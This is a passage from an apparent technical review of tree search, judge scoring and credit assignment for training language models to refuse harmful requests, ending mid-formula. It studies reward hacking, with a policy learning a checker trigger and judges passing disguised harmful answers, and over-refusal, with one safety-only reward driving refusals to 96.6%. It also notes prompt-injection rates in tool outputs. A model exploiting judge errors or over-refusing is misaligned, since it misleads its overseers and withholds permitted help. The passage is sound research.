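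A larger penalty for harm also helps, but it has to be very large. For node B to beat a node with 1% harmful endings and 99% worth 3, each harmful ending would have to score below −147. *BSO* (2026) finds a similar result for training. When the reward is helpfulness minus a fixed penalty for unsafe responses, the best policy is strictly safe only in the limit of an infinite penalty. Such large penalties would make a tree extremely sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly gave −147 to one of ten perfect rollouts, the node's value would drop from 3 to −12.

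The search could instead record each node's share of harmful endings separately from helpfulness, rule out nodes where that share is too high, and choose among the rest by helpfulness. That would reject node A. But catching rarer failures would take many rollouts, because if 5% of a node's endings are harmful, there is a 60% chance that ten rollouts will include none of them.

Choosing A by its average score can be reasonable if all its harmful endings come from one bad step further down, since training can correct that step and A may then become the better node. But the average alone doesn't show whether the harm can be avoided this way, and a preference pair made now trains the policy towards A regardless.

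### Scores from the policy and from outside classifiers

STAIR prompts the policy to judge its own answers. After each rollout, the policy rates the final answer's helpfulness and correctness from 1 to 5 and labels it safe or unsafe, reasoning before each rating. The software then rescales both ratings to between −1 and 1. If it spaces them evenly, a helpfulness rating of 2 becomes −0.5. Since safety is a yes-or-no verdict in practice, a weighted sum with more weight on safety would also rank safe answers first. Unlike that sum, the formula gives harmful answers lower scores the more helpful they are.

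Self-rating removes the need for an outside judge, but a policy that fails to recognise a disguised request as harmful may comply and then rate its own answer as safe. For a detailed harmful answer, that mistake changes the reward from −3 to 3, the largest error the formula allows. The judge also receives only the question and the final answer, so reasoning that contains dangerous instructions but ends in a refusal can still get a positive reward.

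It is hard to predict whether a model will overrate its own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, found that judges were modestly more lenient in safety judgements of responses from their own model family. Every answer in a tree comes from the same policy, so a judge that added the same amount to every helpfulness score would not change the order of the safe answers. Leniency does harm when it leads the judge to classify a borderline unsafe answer as safe.

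An outside classifier removes this dependence on the policy, but its safety label is a poor reward by itself. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The first version of the reward was 1 if the classifier labeled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. After training, the model refused 96.6% of test prompts, up from 12.9%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

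The second version used a reward model's helpfulness score, but capped it at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. With this reward, refusals fell to 5.3%. Two outside judges rated 98.1% and 86.5% of the responses safe, up from 64.7% and 47.5% before training. Safe responses always rank above unsafe ones only if their helpfulness scores stay above −10, since a refusal with a score of −12 would rank below an unsafe answer at −10.

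All the training prompts in this experiment were harmful, so the penalty for refusing taught the model to give safe replies to harmful requests. Other developers want a plain refusal in such cases. Which behaviour to train is a policy choice, and the reward has to reflect it.

A classifier also has its own policy on what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. On the Aegis prompts, its 4-billion-parameter version scored 90.9 out of 100 when controversial cases counted as unsafe and 75.3 when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation data, it scored 67.9 when they counted as unsafe and 80.2 when they counted as safe. A trainer who adopts a classifier without checking its policy may train the model to follow rules that the trainer did not choose.

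Some methods avoid combining the two scores by sorting the prompts first. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores responses to harmful prompts with a moderation service and responses to harmless prompts, including ambiguous ones, with a general reward model. It reports a better balance between safety and refusal than with a single reward model. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) also separates the two kinds of prompt. For harmless prompts, it takes a minimum, so a high safety score cannot make up for low usefulness. Both approaches depend on sorting the prompts correctly, which is hardest for the borderline requests where tree search is most useful.

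### Comparing rollouts in pairs

A judge can also compare two rollouts and say which is better, instead of scoring each one. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* to train agents that call tools. The policy makes four attempts at each task, and GPT-4o compares all six pairs. It reads the whole record of each attempt, including the reasoning and tool calls, so it can mark down a harmful action even if the final message looks fine. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, for a score between 0 and 3. The full reward is this score plus up to 2 points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for length. Because the reward is again a sum, a well-formatted attempt can get a higher reward than a malformed one that the judge preferred.

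The argument for comparing attempts in pairs is that it provides a training signal more often. A judge that labels each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate" will often give all four the same label, which gives GRPO no training signal. A comparison can still separate two acceptable attempts if, for example, only one based its answer on the available files. Comparisons also don't require a written absolute standard that works across very different tasks.

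In one example from the training data, a user asked for a summary of research on sound frequencies in therapy. One of the four attempts found and read a relevant file and scored 2.5. Two answered from general knowledge and scored 1 and 0.5. The fourth refused and scored 2, although the request was harmless and the judge had instructions to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases. The refusal scored above the average of 1.5, so GRPO would make it more likely if the other parts of the reward were equal.

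That average is the same for every group, because the six comparisons among four attempts always award six points in total. The scores therefore show which attempt was best but not whether any of them was safe. If all four are harmful, the least harmful still scores above average, and training makes it more likely. STAIR's reward would be negative for all four, but GRPO would remove that information by subtracting the group average.

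Pairwise scores are also awkward to back up through a tree. A score of 2.5 in one group can't be used to compare that rollout with one from another group, so the value estimates of different nodes are comparable only if the judge compares endings across the whole tree. That takes 28 comparisons for 8 endings and 8,128 for the 128 endings that Cao and colleagues allowed. Comparing only small samples from sibling branches would take far fewer, and would be enough to make preference pairs.

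Agarwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of judge. The model trained with pairwise comparisons refused 87% of harmful tasks and followed malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs 33% of the time. The model trained with single labels refused 79% and followed hidden instructions 44% of the time. But across six further runs of the pairwise method, refusal rates ranged from 75% to 94%, and rates of following hidden instructions from 25% to 43%. The single-label results fall within the first range and just above the second, so this is weak evidence for pairwise comparisons. Their advantage may also shrink during training, because ties rose from about half of all comparisons to about three quarters, and a group with only ties is as uninformative as one with identical labels.

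Judges are also sensitive to the order in which they see the two attempts. In one training run, GPT-4o preferred the first-shown attempt in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order so that no attempt has a consistent advantage, but this leaves noise in the reward. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured such noise by repeating the same comparisons 50 times with two smaller OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. It took 11 votes to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability, which would mean 66 calls to compare every pair in a group of four attempts. The study deliberately used responses of similar quality, so comparing a clearly harmful attempt with a clearly safe one should take fewer votes.

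Repeating a comparison does not help if the judge is consistently wrong. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that judges tend to like but that do not improve an answer. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. A policy can learn to produce such features during training, so absolute scores are probably safer for deciding whether an ending is harmful. Pairwise comparisons are better suited to ranking endings already judged harmless.

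## Sharing value estimates across branches

Once the judge has scored every ending, backup turns the scores into a value for each earlier step. Training uses the differences between these values because it should reinforce a step only if that step did better than the others the policy could have taken at that point.

### A backup worked by hand

For example, a user in a three-turn conversation wants to get into an email account. The policy writes two alternative first replies. Reply A asks how the user lost access, and reply B accepts that the account is theirs. Each branch splits in two at the second turn and again at the third, which makes eight endings. The judge scores a safe ending 1 and a harmful one 0.

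| First reply | Second reply | Scores of the two endings | Value of second reply | Advantage of second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1: points to the provider's recovery page | 1, 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| A | A2: explains how security questions work | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | B1: points to the provider's recovery page | 1, 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | B2: offers ways around the password | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

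*Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule. The value of an ending is its score, and the value of any earlier node is the average of its children's values. Reply A is therefore worth (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, reply B is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the opening prompt is worth 0.625.

A branch's advantage is its value minus the average value of all the branches from the same node, including itself. Reply A has an advantage of +0.125 and reply B has −0.125. Among the final replies, only the pair under A2 has different values, so the safe one gets +0.5, the harmful one −0.5, and the other six 0.

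Two of the three harmful endings come from B2. B2 gets most of the blame for them (−0.5), and B gets a little (−0.125). The final replies get none, because both endings from B2 are harmful. In the harmful dialogue through A2, the final reply gets most of the blame, and reply A still gets credit for being the better opening.

GRPO would treat the eight dialogues as one group. Before dividing by the standard deviation, it would give every turn of a harmful dialogue −0.625 and every turn of a safe one +0.375. The tree splits that amount among the turns. Along the harmful path through A2, the advantages are 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.625. The sum along any path equals the ending's score minus the value of the opening prompt. The two methods can also give the same reply advantages of opposite sign. In the safe dialogues through B1, GRPO would reward reply B, while the tree rates it slightly worse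 than reply A.

Averaging over children gives the same result as averaging over rollouts only when every child has the same number of rollouts. MCTS sends more rollouts down promising branches. If nine rollouts pass through a branch with value 1 and one passes through a branch with value 0, the average over rollouts is 0.9, but the average over children is 0.5. The policy generated each branch once, so 0.5 is the better estimate of how it behaves without search.

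*TreeAdv* (2026) compared averaging over a step's descendants with taking the maximum, which credits the step with its best descendant. Training with the maximum improved faster at first but then levelled off. In refusal training the maximum would be close to useless, because the policy can refuse at almost any point, so nearly every node has some safe ending below it.

Shared turns cause another problem when the software splits the tree into complete dialogues for training. Reply A appears in four of the eight dialogues, so the policy would train on it four times. Cao and colleagues divide each turn's contribution by the number of dialogues that contain it. Without this correction, the policy drifted quickly from its starting point and its output became steadily more random. When they applied the same division to the critic's training, the output lost its variety and the model went back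 to answering without asking questions.

### Why four related endings are worth fewer than four

The four endings used to estimate the value of reply A are not independent, because both endings under A2 depend on the same second reply. An unlucky second reply affects two scores at once.

Suppose that the choice of second reply adds variance $s_2^2$ to the final score, and the choice of final reply adds $s_3^2$. Four separate rollouts from reply A would have four different second replies, and the variance of their average would be

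$$\frac{s_2^2 + s_3^2}{4}$$

The tree has only two second replies below A, so the variation they add averages out over two draws instead of four. The variation from the final replies still averages out over four. The variance is therefore

$$\frac{s_2^2}{2} + \frac{s_3^2}{4}$$

The tree's variance is larger by a factor of $1 + \rho$, where $\rho = s_2^2/(s_2^2 + s_3^2)$ is the share of the variance that comes from the second turn. If the second reply settles the outcome, $\rho = 1$ and the four endings give the same variance as two independent ones, but if everything depends on the final reply, $\rho = 0$ and sharing adds no variance. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses their theory of cluster sampling to analyse shared beginnings.

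In return, the tree needs less text. Below reply A it has 2 second turns and 4 final turns, 6 in all, while four separate rollouts need 8. Six turns would pay for three separate rollouts, with a variance of $(s_2^2 + s_3^2)/3$. The tree has the lower variance for the same number of turns only if

$$s_3^2 > 2s_2^2$$

For example, if half of A's endings are safe, the total variance is 0.25. When the second turn contributes 0.05 and the final turn 0.20, the tree's estimate has a variance of 0.075, compared with 0.083 for three separate rollouts. When they contribute 0.10 and 0.15, the tree's variance rises to 0.088, which is worse than separate rollouts. The tree also requires more judging, since it has four endings to score instead of three. If calls to the judge are the main expense, separate rollouts are never worse.

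The tree is therefore often a poor choice for judging one early reply, particularly in refusal training, where a reply in the middle of the conversation may determine how it ends. But the same six turns also provide two endings for each second reply, whereas separate rollouts provide only one. The tree makes most sense when the trainer also wants to improve the later replies.

### What a shared history does for comparisons

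When branches share the earlier part of a conversation, averaging their outcomes gives a noisier estimate than averaging the same number of separate conversations. But comparisons between sibling replies are more precise, because the earlier turns are identical and can't explain why one branch ended better.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, work out the size of this effect. They run $K$ siblings from a node and subtract from each score the average of the other $K - 1$. Let $W$ be the average variance of scores among rollouts from the same node, and $B$ the variance between the true values of different nodes at that depth. The variance of the resulting advantage is

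$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,W$$

compared with $\frac{K}{K-1}(W + B)$ for $K$ independent rollouts from the opening prompt. The proof splits the total variance into the part that arises before the branch point and the part that arises after it. Siblings have the same past, so the earlier part cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

If we treat the eight endings of the worked tree as the whole population, their total variance is 0.234. About 0.172 of this is between the four second replies and 0.0625 is within them. With $K = 2$, the difference between two final replies that share a history has a variance of 0.125, compared with 0.469 for replies from independent dialogues.

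Low variance alone does not make a comparison useful, because sibling branches that all end the same way have no variance but also no difference to compare. An experiment by He and colleagues showed this by branching where the policy was most certain. Success on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, fell to 60.8%, compared with 64.5% when branch points were random and 67.8% when they were where the policy was least certain.

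GRPO reached 62.1% on the same task with 8 rollouts per prompt, while branching had a budget of 13 before subsampling. An unbranched version with about 13 rollouts reached only 62.4%, so extra rollouts do not explain the gain. Two siblings per branch point gave 64.8%, four gave 67.8%, and eight gave 67.9%. With branching, the size of the training updates also varied about half as much as under GRPO. All three of the study's tasks had automatic checks on success, which refusal training lacks.

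Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, studied a tree with a single branch point, between a model's reasoning and its answer. The policy writes $K$ separate lines of reasoning, then $M$ answers from each. Their approximate analysis shows that the noise in the estimated advantage of a line of reasoning shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. Increasing $K$ alone can't reduce the noise below a certain level, because the estimate for each line of reasoning still depends on the few answers sampled from it.

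A 3-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained with four lines of reasoning and four answers for each line. It scored 65.1% with sixteen lines and one answer for each. Both arrangements produce 16 answers, but a training step took 133 seconds with four lines and 225 seconds with sixteen, because reasoning is longer than the answers and the first arrangement generates less of it. A second model showed nearly the same time saving but almost no difference in mathematics accuracy (18.1% against 17.9%). The time saving therefore looks more dependable than the accuracy gain.

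This result and the variance formula for reply A both imply that evidence about a step has to come from rollouts below it, and that these rollouts should split as soon after the step as possible.

A baseline computed from a small group of siblings is still noisy. With two siblings, each one's baseline is a single other score. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds two advantages, one relative to the other rollouts in the same tree and one relative to the rollouts in every tree grown from the prompt. The larger group makes the baseline less noisy but brings back some of the variation that shared histories remove.

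### When siblings are not comparable

Comparing siblings also assumes that they were all sampled in the same way. Fu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a method chooses branch points based on the steps already sampled. The method they start from finds a step to which the policy assigned low probability, then samples an alternative from that step's parent. Only the original step was selected for its low probability. If such steps tend to end badly, the original will look worse than its sibling, even though the same policy sampled both from the same parent.

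The bias is larger when the selection depends on how a rollout ended. Suppose that 80% of rollouts from a node end safely, and the trainer returns to it because one rollout ended harmfully. If safe endings score 1 and harmful endings score 0, two fresh rollouts have an expected average of 0.8, but including the original lowers it to (0 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53. A method that looks for surprising failures, as TRACE does, will therefore underestimate the value of the nodes it chooses if it counts the failures that led it to choose them. Estimating the value from only the fresh rollouts avoids this.

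Fu and colleagues keep the original step but correct its value using its rank in the selection and how closely the selection score tracked results in the previous batch. They also sample several fresh siblings, whose values should differ only by chance. Early in training, the gap in value was measurable between selected and fresh steps but close to zero between pairs of fresh steps. On question-answering tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method beat an earlier tree method by 1.31 and 1.07 percentage points. These gains are small, especially since the reported results come from the checkpoint with the highest average on the evaluation questions.

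### Conversation Forests

*Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025) applies sibling comparisons to whole conversations. The policy plays a doctor and asks a simulated patient two questions. GPT-4o then reads the conversation and proposes a diagnosis, and a separate copy of GPT-4o compares it with the correct one. An exact match scores 1, a related diagnosis 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

For each case, the policy writes four opening questions and four follow-ups to each, which gives 16 endings. An opening question's reward is the average reward of the four endings below it. The method compares each follow-up only with the other follow-ups to the same opening question, so a good follow-up does not lose credit because the opening question was poor.

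It then normalises rewards separately at each depth. Normalising both levels together would give the openings small advantages and let the follow-ups dominate training, because there are four times as many follow-ups as openings, and the openings' rewards are averages, which vary less than single scores.

Depth-wise normalisation can also magnify noise. In the email tree, the first replies have advantages of +0.125 and −0.125. The standard deviation at that depth is 0.125, so normalisation turns them into +1 and −1. With only two first replies, any gap between their values would give the same result, however small. The gap here, between 0.75 and 0.5, could easily be chance, since each value is based on only four endings. Savage's four openings per case reduce this problem but don't remove it.

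Savage compared the branched method with an unbranched version that used 10 separate two-question conversations per case. Both versions generated 20 questions.

| Model | Before training | Unbranched training | Branched training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 45.5% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

The percentages are shares of the available diagnosis points. The branched models gained 3 to 4 points over the originals. The gap is much larger for Ministral, mainly because unbranched training made that model worse. Neither supervised fine-tuning beforehand nor a penalty for drifting from the original model improved the unbranched version.

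Savage also had three medical providers rate the questions from 100 Llama conversations on a scale from 1 (very open) to 5 (yes or no). The branched model's questions were more open, averaging 2.7 compared with 3.1 for the unbranched model (p = 0.04). Branching may have taught the model to ask opening questions that leave more room for useful follow-ups.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing credit, because the branched version also received 60% more feedback. When the two versions were matched on number of questions, the branched one had 16 graded endings per case and the unbranched one had 10. Savage reports one accuracy score per model, with no margin of error, and uses the same diagnostician and grader in training and testing.

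Cao and colleagues' medical dialogues provide some support. A fixed tree that branched in two at every turn beat GRPO in all nine combinations of model size and test set, by 0.4 to 4.4 points averaged over five runs. The smallest differences were within the variation between runs. This comparison isn't matched for feedback either, because GRPO used 32 dialogues per case and a binary tree over eight turns can have many more endings.

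The benefit may carry over to refusal, but this is an inference. There is good reason to expect it, because an opening reply that accepts a doubtful claim can shape the rest of a conversation, much as an opening question shapes a medical interview. But the medical grader had a correct diagnosis to check against, and the simulated patient was not trying to mislead the doctor. Mixed endings will also be rarer in refusal training than in this experiment, where the models earned only about half of the points.

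### Keeping safety scores local

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRISM* that the search should not pass safety scores up the tree at all. PRISM trains vision-language models to reason in four fixed stages: analysing the user's text, describing the image in light of the question, considering the two together, and writing the answer. The search samples three candidates at each stage and runs for up to 200 iterations.

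For harmful requests, GPT-4o scores the safety of each step, and the score applies only to that step. For harmless requests, GPT-4o compares each step with a reference solution, and these helpfulness scores propagate up the tree in the usual way. The software then makes preference pairs from steps whose values differ by more than 0.4, if the better one scores at least 0.8.

The argument for treating the scores differently is that signs of harmful intent can appear at any stage. Suppose the user's text is harmless alone but asks for something dangerous when combined with the image. In the first stage, the model correctly classifies the text as breaking no rule. If it then fails to detect the danger in the third stage and answers, backup lowers the value of the first step even though that step was accurate.

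Li and colleagues tested the choice on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on two safety benchmarks and the model's helpfulness score, which was 54.4 before any safety training.

| Training | Attacks succeeding, JailbreakV-mini | Attacks succeeding, MIS | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| With plain step-level DPO | 7.8% | 6.9% | 33.0 |
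| With tree search, safety scores backed up | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
| With tree search, safety scores kept local | 0.38% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

Keeping the scores local gave the best result on all three measures. Each result is a single figure without a margin of error, but the helpfulness gap of almost 6 points is large enough to take seriously.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of STAIR, which backs up a combined score, on the same 1,000 examples as a small version of PRISM. On the harder part of MIS, attacks succeeded 33.2% of the time against STAIR and 13.0% against PRISM. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of backup, because PRISM also has separate stages for describing the image and relating it to the text, and STAIR was designed for text alone.

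### When an earlier step should share the blame

PRISM's argument leaves out the option of training on advantages instead of raw values. If a first step is innocent, its siblings lead to harm just as often. Suppose two equally good first steps each lead to a harmful ending 30% of the time. Backup lowers both values to 0.7, so the difference is zero and training penalizes neither step.

But this holds only on average. With four independent rollouts from each step, the two estimates will differ by 0.5 or more about 24% of the time. A trainer who turned such gaps into preference pairs would teach the policy arbitrary preferences between equally good steps. More rollouts reduce the problem. PRISM's early steps probably had dozens of visits each, so chance probably doesn't fully explain its result.

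PRISM pairs steps at the same level of the tree, and its description doesn't require them to have the same parent. A step could therefore lose a comparison because of what came before it, a problem that sibling comparisons avoid.

Extra rollouts cannot fix a more basic problem. An accurate description of an image may make a harmful answer more likely because it gives the model more to work with. Backup would then correctly assign higher safety values to vague descriptions, and training would make the descriptions vaguer, which would reduce helpfulness. Helpfulness did fall when Li and colleagues backed up the safety scores, but they did not test whether this was the reason.

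Local scores have the opposite weakness. In the email example, accepting the user's claim looks harmless by itself, so a judge that scores only that step may well pass it. Only the rollouts show that it leads to harm more often. PRISM's judge was given unusually detailed information, because people had already labeled the type of violation in each request and each stage had a defined purpose. For harmful requests, PRISM in effect uses GPT-4o as a process reward model, and so gives up the main advantage of running rollouts to the end.

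A harmful ending should count against an earlier step when a sibling step avoided the harm in a way the trainer would also want on harmless requests. Asking how the user lost access to an account meets this condition because it is a reasonable reply to the real owner, but describing an image vaguely does not. The search can check the condition by running the same kinds of step on harmless requests and propagating helpfulness scores up the tree.

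The blame a step receives also depends on how well the policy currently handles the later steps. *RTPO* (2026), on training agents over several turns, notes that even a strong action can end with a score of zero if the policy makes mistakes afterwards. The action's value will rise once training has corrected those mistakes, so values from an old tree may penalise a step for mistakes the policy no longer makes. This is a reason to train the later steps first, or to build new trees after each round.

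### Tree-structured data for reward models

Responses that share a beginning can also help train the reward model. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of responses to compare affects a reward model. Its dataset contains pairs of complete responses from a tree, many of which share their first part, instead of the usual pairs of independently written responses. The preference labels apply to complete responses, so the method doesn't pass values back up the tree.

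In this theory, a reward model can compare responses indirectly. If people prefer response 1 to response 2, and response 2 closely resembles response 3, the model has some evidence of how response 1 compares with response 3. Such links can form longer chains, but each link adds uncertainty. The theory measures a dataset by the average uncertainty in comparing two randomly chosen responses, using the least uncertain chain for each pair.

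The tree has the advantage when the task is very diverse and the links between similar responses are themselves uncertain. With $n$ comparisons, its upper bound on uncertainty is then lower by a factor of about

$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how fast uncertainty within a group of similar responses shrinks as the groups become smaller. The factor approaches $\log n/\log\log n$ when $\alpha$ is close to 0. For 20,000 comparisons that is about 4.3, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the factor is only about 1.4, and both figures ignore unknown constants. If the links between similar responses carry almost no uncertainty, independent responses have the lower bound instead. On less diverse tasks the two bounds are equal. A lower upper bound doesn't prove that the actual uncertainty is lower, so the case for trees rests mainly on the experiments.

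Qiu and colleagues built datasets of about 20,000 pairs of each kind for conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries. GPT-4 chose the better response in each pair. They trained a reward model on each dataset, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies.

| Task | Tree-trained judge beats independent-pair judge | Tree-trained judge beats fine-tuning alone |
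|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% | 78% |
| School mathematics | 63% | 65% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 66% |
| Average | 65% | 70% |

GPT-4 produced the training labels and also judged the final comparisons, so the win rates could partly reflect how well each policy learned to match GPT-4's preferences. The mathematics task provides an independent check. The policy trained with the tree-based reward model solved 51% of the test problems, compared with 43% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 36% before reinforcement learning.

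Trees also cut the average length of the text to compare by 21%, since a labeler can skip the part that two responses share. The length barely fell for dialogue summaries.

The conversation data came from a collection covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the study did not measure refusal separately. Its method would suit refusal training if it helps a reward model tell siblings apart, since a search relies on those comparisons. Labels on unfinished responses would be a poor shortcut, because when Qiu and colleagues included them in the training data, the reward model was worse at picking out good responses than one trained only on complete responses.

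## How errors in the judge change the search

The value estimates in a tree are averages of the judge's verdicts, so any error in the verdicts carries over into the search. A judge that only answers yes or no can miss, by passing a harmful ending as safe, or raise a false alarm, by marking a harmless ending as harmful. Some of these errors average out over many rollouts and some do not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks in training, concludes that whether errors average out matters more than the error rate.

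### Errors that average out

Suppose the judge raises a false alarm on a share $a$ of harmless endings and misses a share $b$ of harmful ones, and that these rates are the same in every branch. If a node's rollouts end safely with probability $v$, the judge passes them with probability

$$v(1-a) + (1-v)\,b = b + (1-a-b)\,v$$

The first term, $b$, is the same for every sibling, so it cancels when the search compares them. The measured gap between two siblings is therefore the true gap multiplied by $1-a-b$. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.15$, this factor is 0.8, and the drop from 0.8 to 0.2 in the email example would be measured as a drop from 0.79 to 0.31.

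The better sibling still has the higher expected score, but it takes more rollouts to tell the two apart. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so a gap 0.8 times as wide takes $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6, times as many rollouts to detect. Telling a node with 50% safe endings from one with 45% took about 800 rollouts from each with a perfect judge, and takes about 1,240 with this one. The number of rollouts grows by a larger factor when nearly all endings are safe, as they often are in refusal training, because the judge's errors add variation to scores that would otherwise be almost identical. Telling 95% from 90% takes about 490 rollouts from each node instead of 220.

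Gupta and Joshi show that the same factor scales the training signal in GRPO, where subtracting the group average removes the constant term. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes the effect over a whole training run. Random errors mainly slow learning when the factor is positive. When it is zero, training has no direction, and when it is negative, training makes wrong answers more common. The type of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in the code-generation experiments scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With the factor at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors rejected good code and 14.6 when most accepted bad code. If this carries over to refusal, misses do more damage than false alarms at the same total error rate.

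Random errors cause a different problem for a search that looks for failures. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 endings are harmful. The judge flags 8 or 9 of them, but also about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of the flagged endings are false alarms. A method like TRACE, which sends extra branches to rollouts that failed unexpectedly, would send most of those branches to harmless answers. When the false alarms are random, fresh rollouts from those nodes mostly pass, so the search wastes compute but loses little else.

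### Errors that favour one branch

An error is random in this sense only if its probability depends on whether the text is harmful and on nothing else about the text. Judges rarely meet that condition. They are more likely to miss a harmful answer that looks like ordinary help than one that is openly harmful.

Suppose that in branch A of the email example, the model asks how the user lost access, and the few harmful answers that follow openly describe breaking in. In branch B, the model accepts that the account belongs to the user, and the harmful answers that follow read like account-recovery advice. The judge misses 15% of the harmful answers in A and 80% of those in B, and it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers in each.

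| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Endings that are really safe | 90% | 60% |
| Safe endings that the judge passes | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Harmful endings that the judge passes | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 | 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 |
| Judge's average score | 0.87 | 0.89 |

B produces four times as much harm as A but gets the higher score. The ranking reverses when the judge misses more than 75% of B's harmful endings.

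More rollouts make the wrong ranking more likely. With 100 rollouts from each branch, B ranks ahead about two-thirds of the time, compared with 92% of the time with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. More rollouts reduce the noise in B's estimate, which is about 0.10 after ten rollouts, but they don't reduce the overestimate of 0.29.

The selection rule then gives more of the budget to B. With $c = 1$ and averages at their expected values, B gets about 58% of the first 1,000 visits, 71% of the first 10,000 and 88% of the first 100,000. Trees for refusal training are usually much smaller (PRISM ran at most 200 iterations per search), so the search would treat A and B as about equal. This is still a serious loss, because a trainer who keeps only pairs with a clear gap in value would discard this one, although A is far safer. If the judge missed all of B's harmful endings, B would score 0.97,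 and with 100 rollouts from each branch, B would average higher than A more than 99% of the time.

Tree search is particularly exposed to this kind of error because all rollouts below a node share its opening, including anything in it that misleads the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics study in which a checker's failures correlated at 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of that. At that correlation, averaging eight verdicts reduces the error only about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. A second judge helps if it makes mistakes on different texts, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

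Training can then spread the error, because a policy learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic errors can slow training, stall it or ruin it, depending on their type. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger, the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. The policy did not learn to produce a trigger that worked only half the time.

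Tree search could well make this worse. It samples many continuations, so it is more likely to find a rare trigger. It also compares siblings that are identical up to the branch point, which is an efficient way to credit the reward to the trigger and train the policy to produce it.

### Picking the highest of many scores

Even purely random errors cause problems when the search picks the highest-scoring branch. If several branches are equally good, the highest score probably includes a positive error and so overstates that branch's value. The table shows the average overstatement for normally distributed noise. The last column instead covers a case where one branch is better than the rest by one standard deviation of the noise.

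| Branches compared | Average overestimate of the highest, in standard deviations | Chance that the one better branch scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 55% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 26% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 11% |

If 16 branches each have a 50% chance of ending safely and each is estimated from 20 rollouts, the standard deviation of an estimate is about 0.11. The branch with the highest estimate will appear to end safely about 70% of the time. Estimating its rate again from fresh rollouts corrects this error, as it does for nodes chosen because of a surprising failure. Step-level preference pairs exaggerate the difference between branches, because the preferred branch was probably lucky and the rejected one unlucky. Even with only four of these identical branches, the highest and lowest estimates differ by 0.23 on average.

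Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score to believe. Let $\mu$ be the average true value across branches, $V$ the variance of the true values and $N$ the variance of the noise, and suppose that both follow normal distributions and that the noise averages zero. A branch with a measured score of $s$ then has an expected true value of

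$$\mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{V}{V+N}$$

If true values vary across branches with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise is 0.11 as before, a branch that scores 0.2 above average is probably only about 0.09 better than average.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed that searching harder can make the result worse. This formula doesn't predict that, because under it a higher score still means a higher expected value, so extra search is at worst wasteful. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and used the large one to measure the true score, which rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

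When the policy writes $n$ answers and the small model picks the best, the true gain follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

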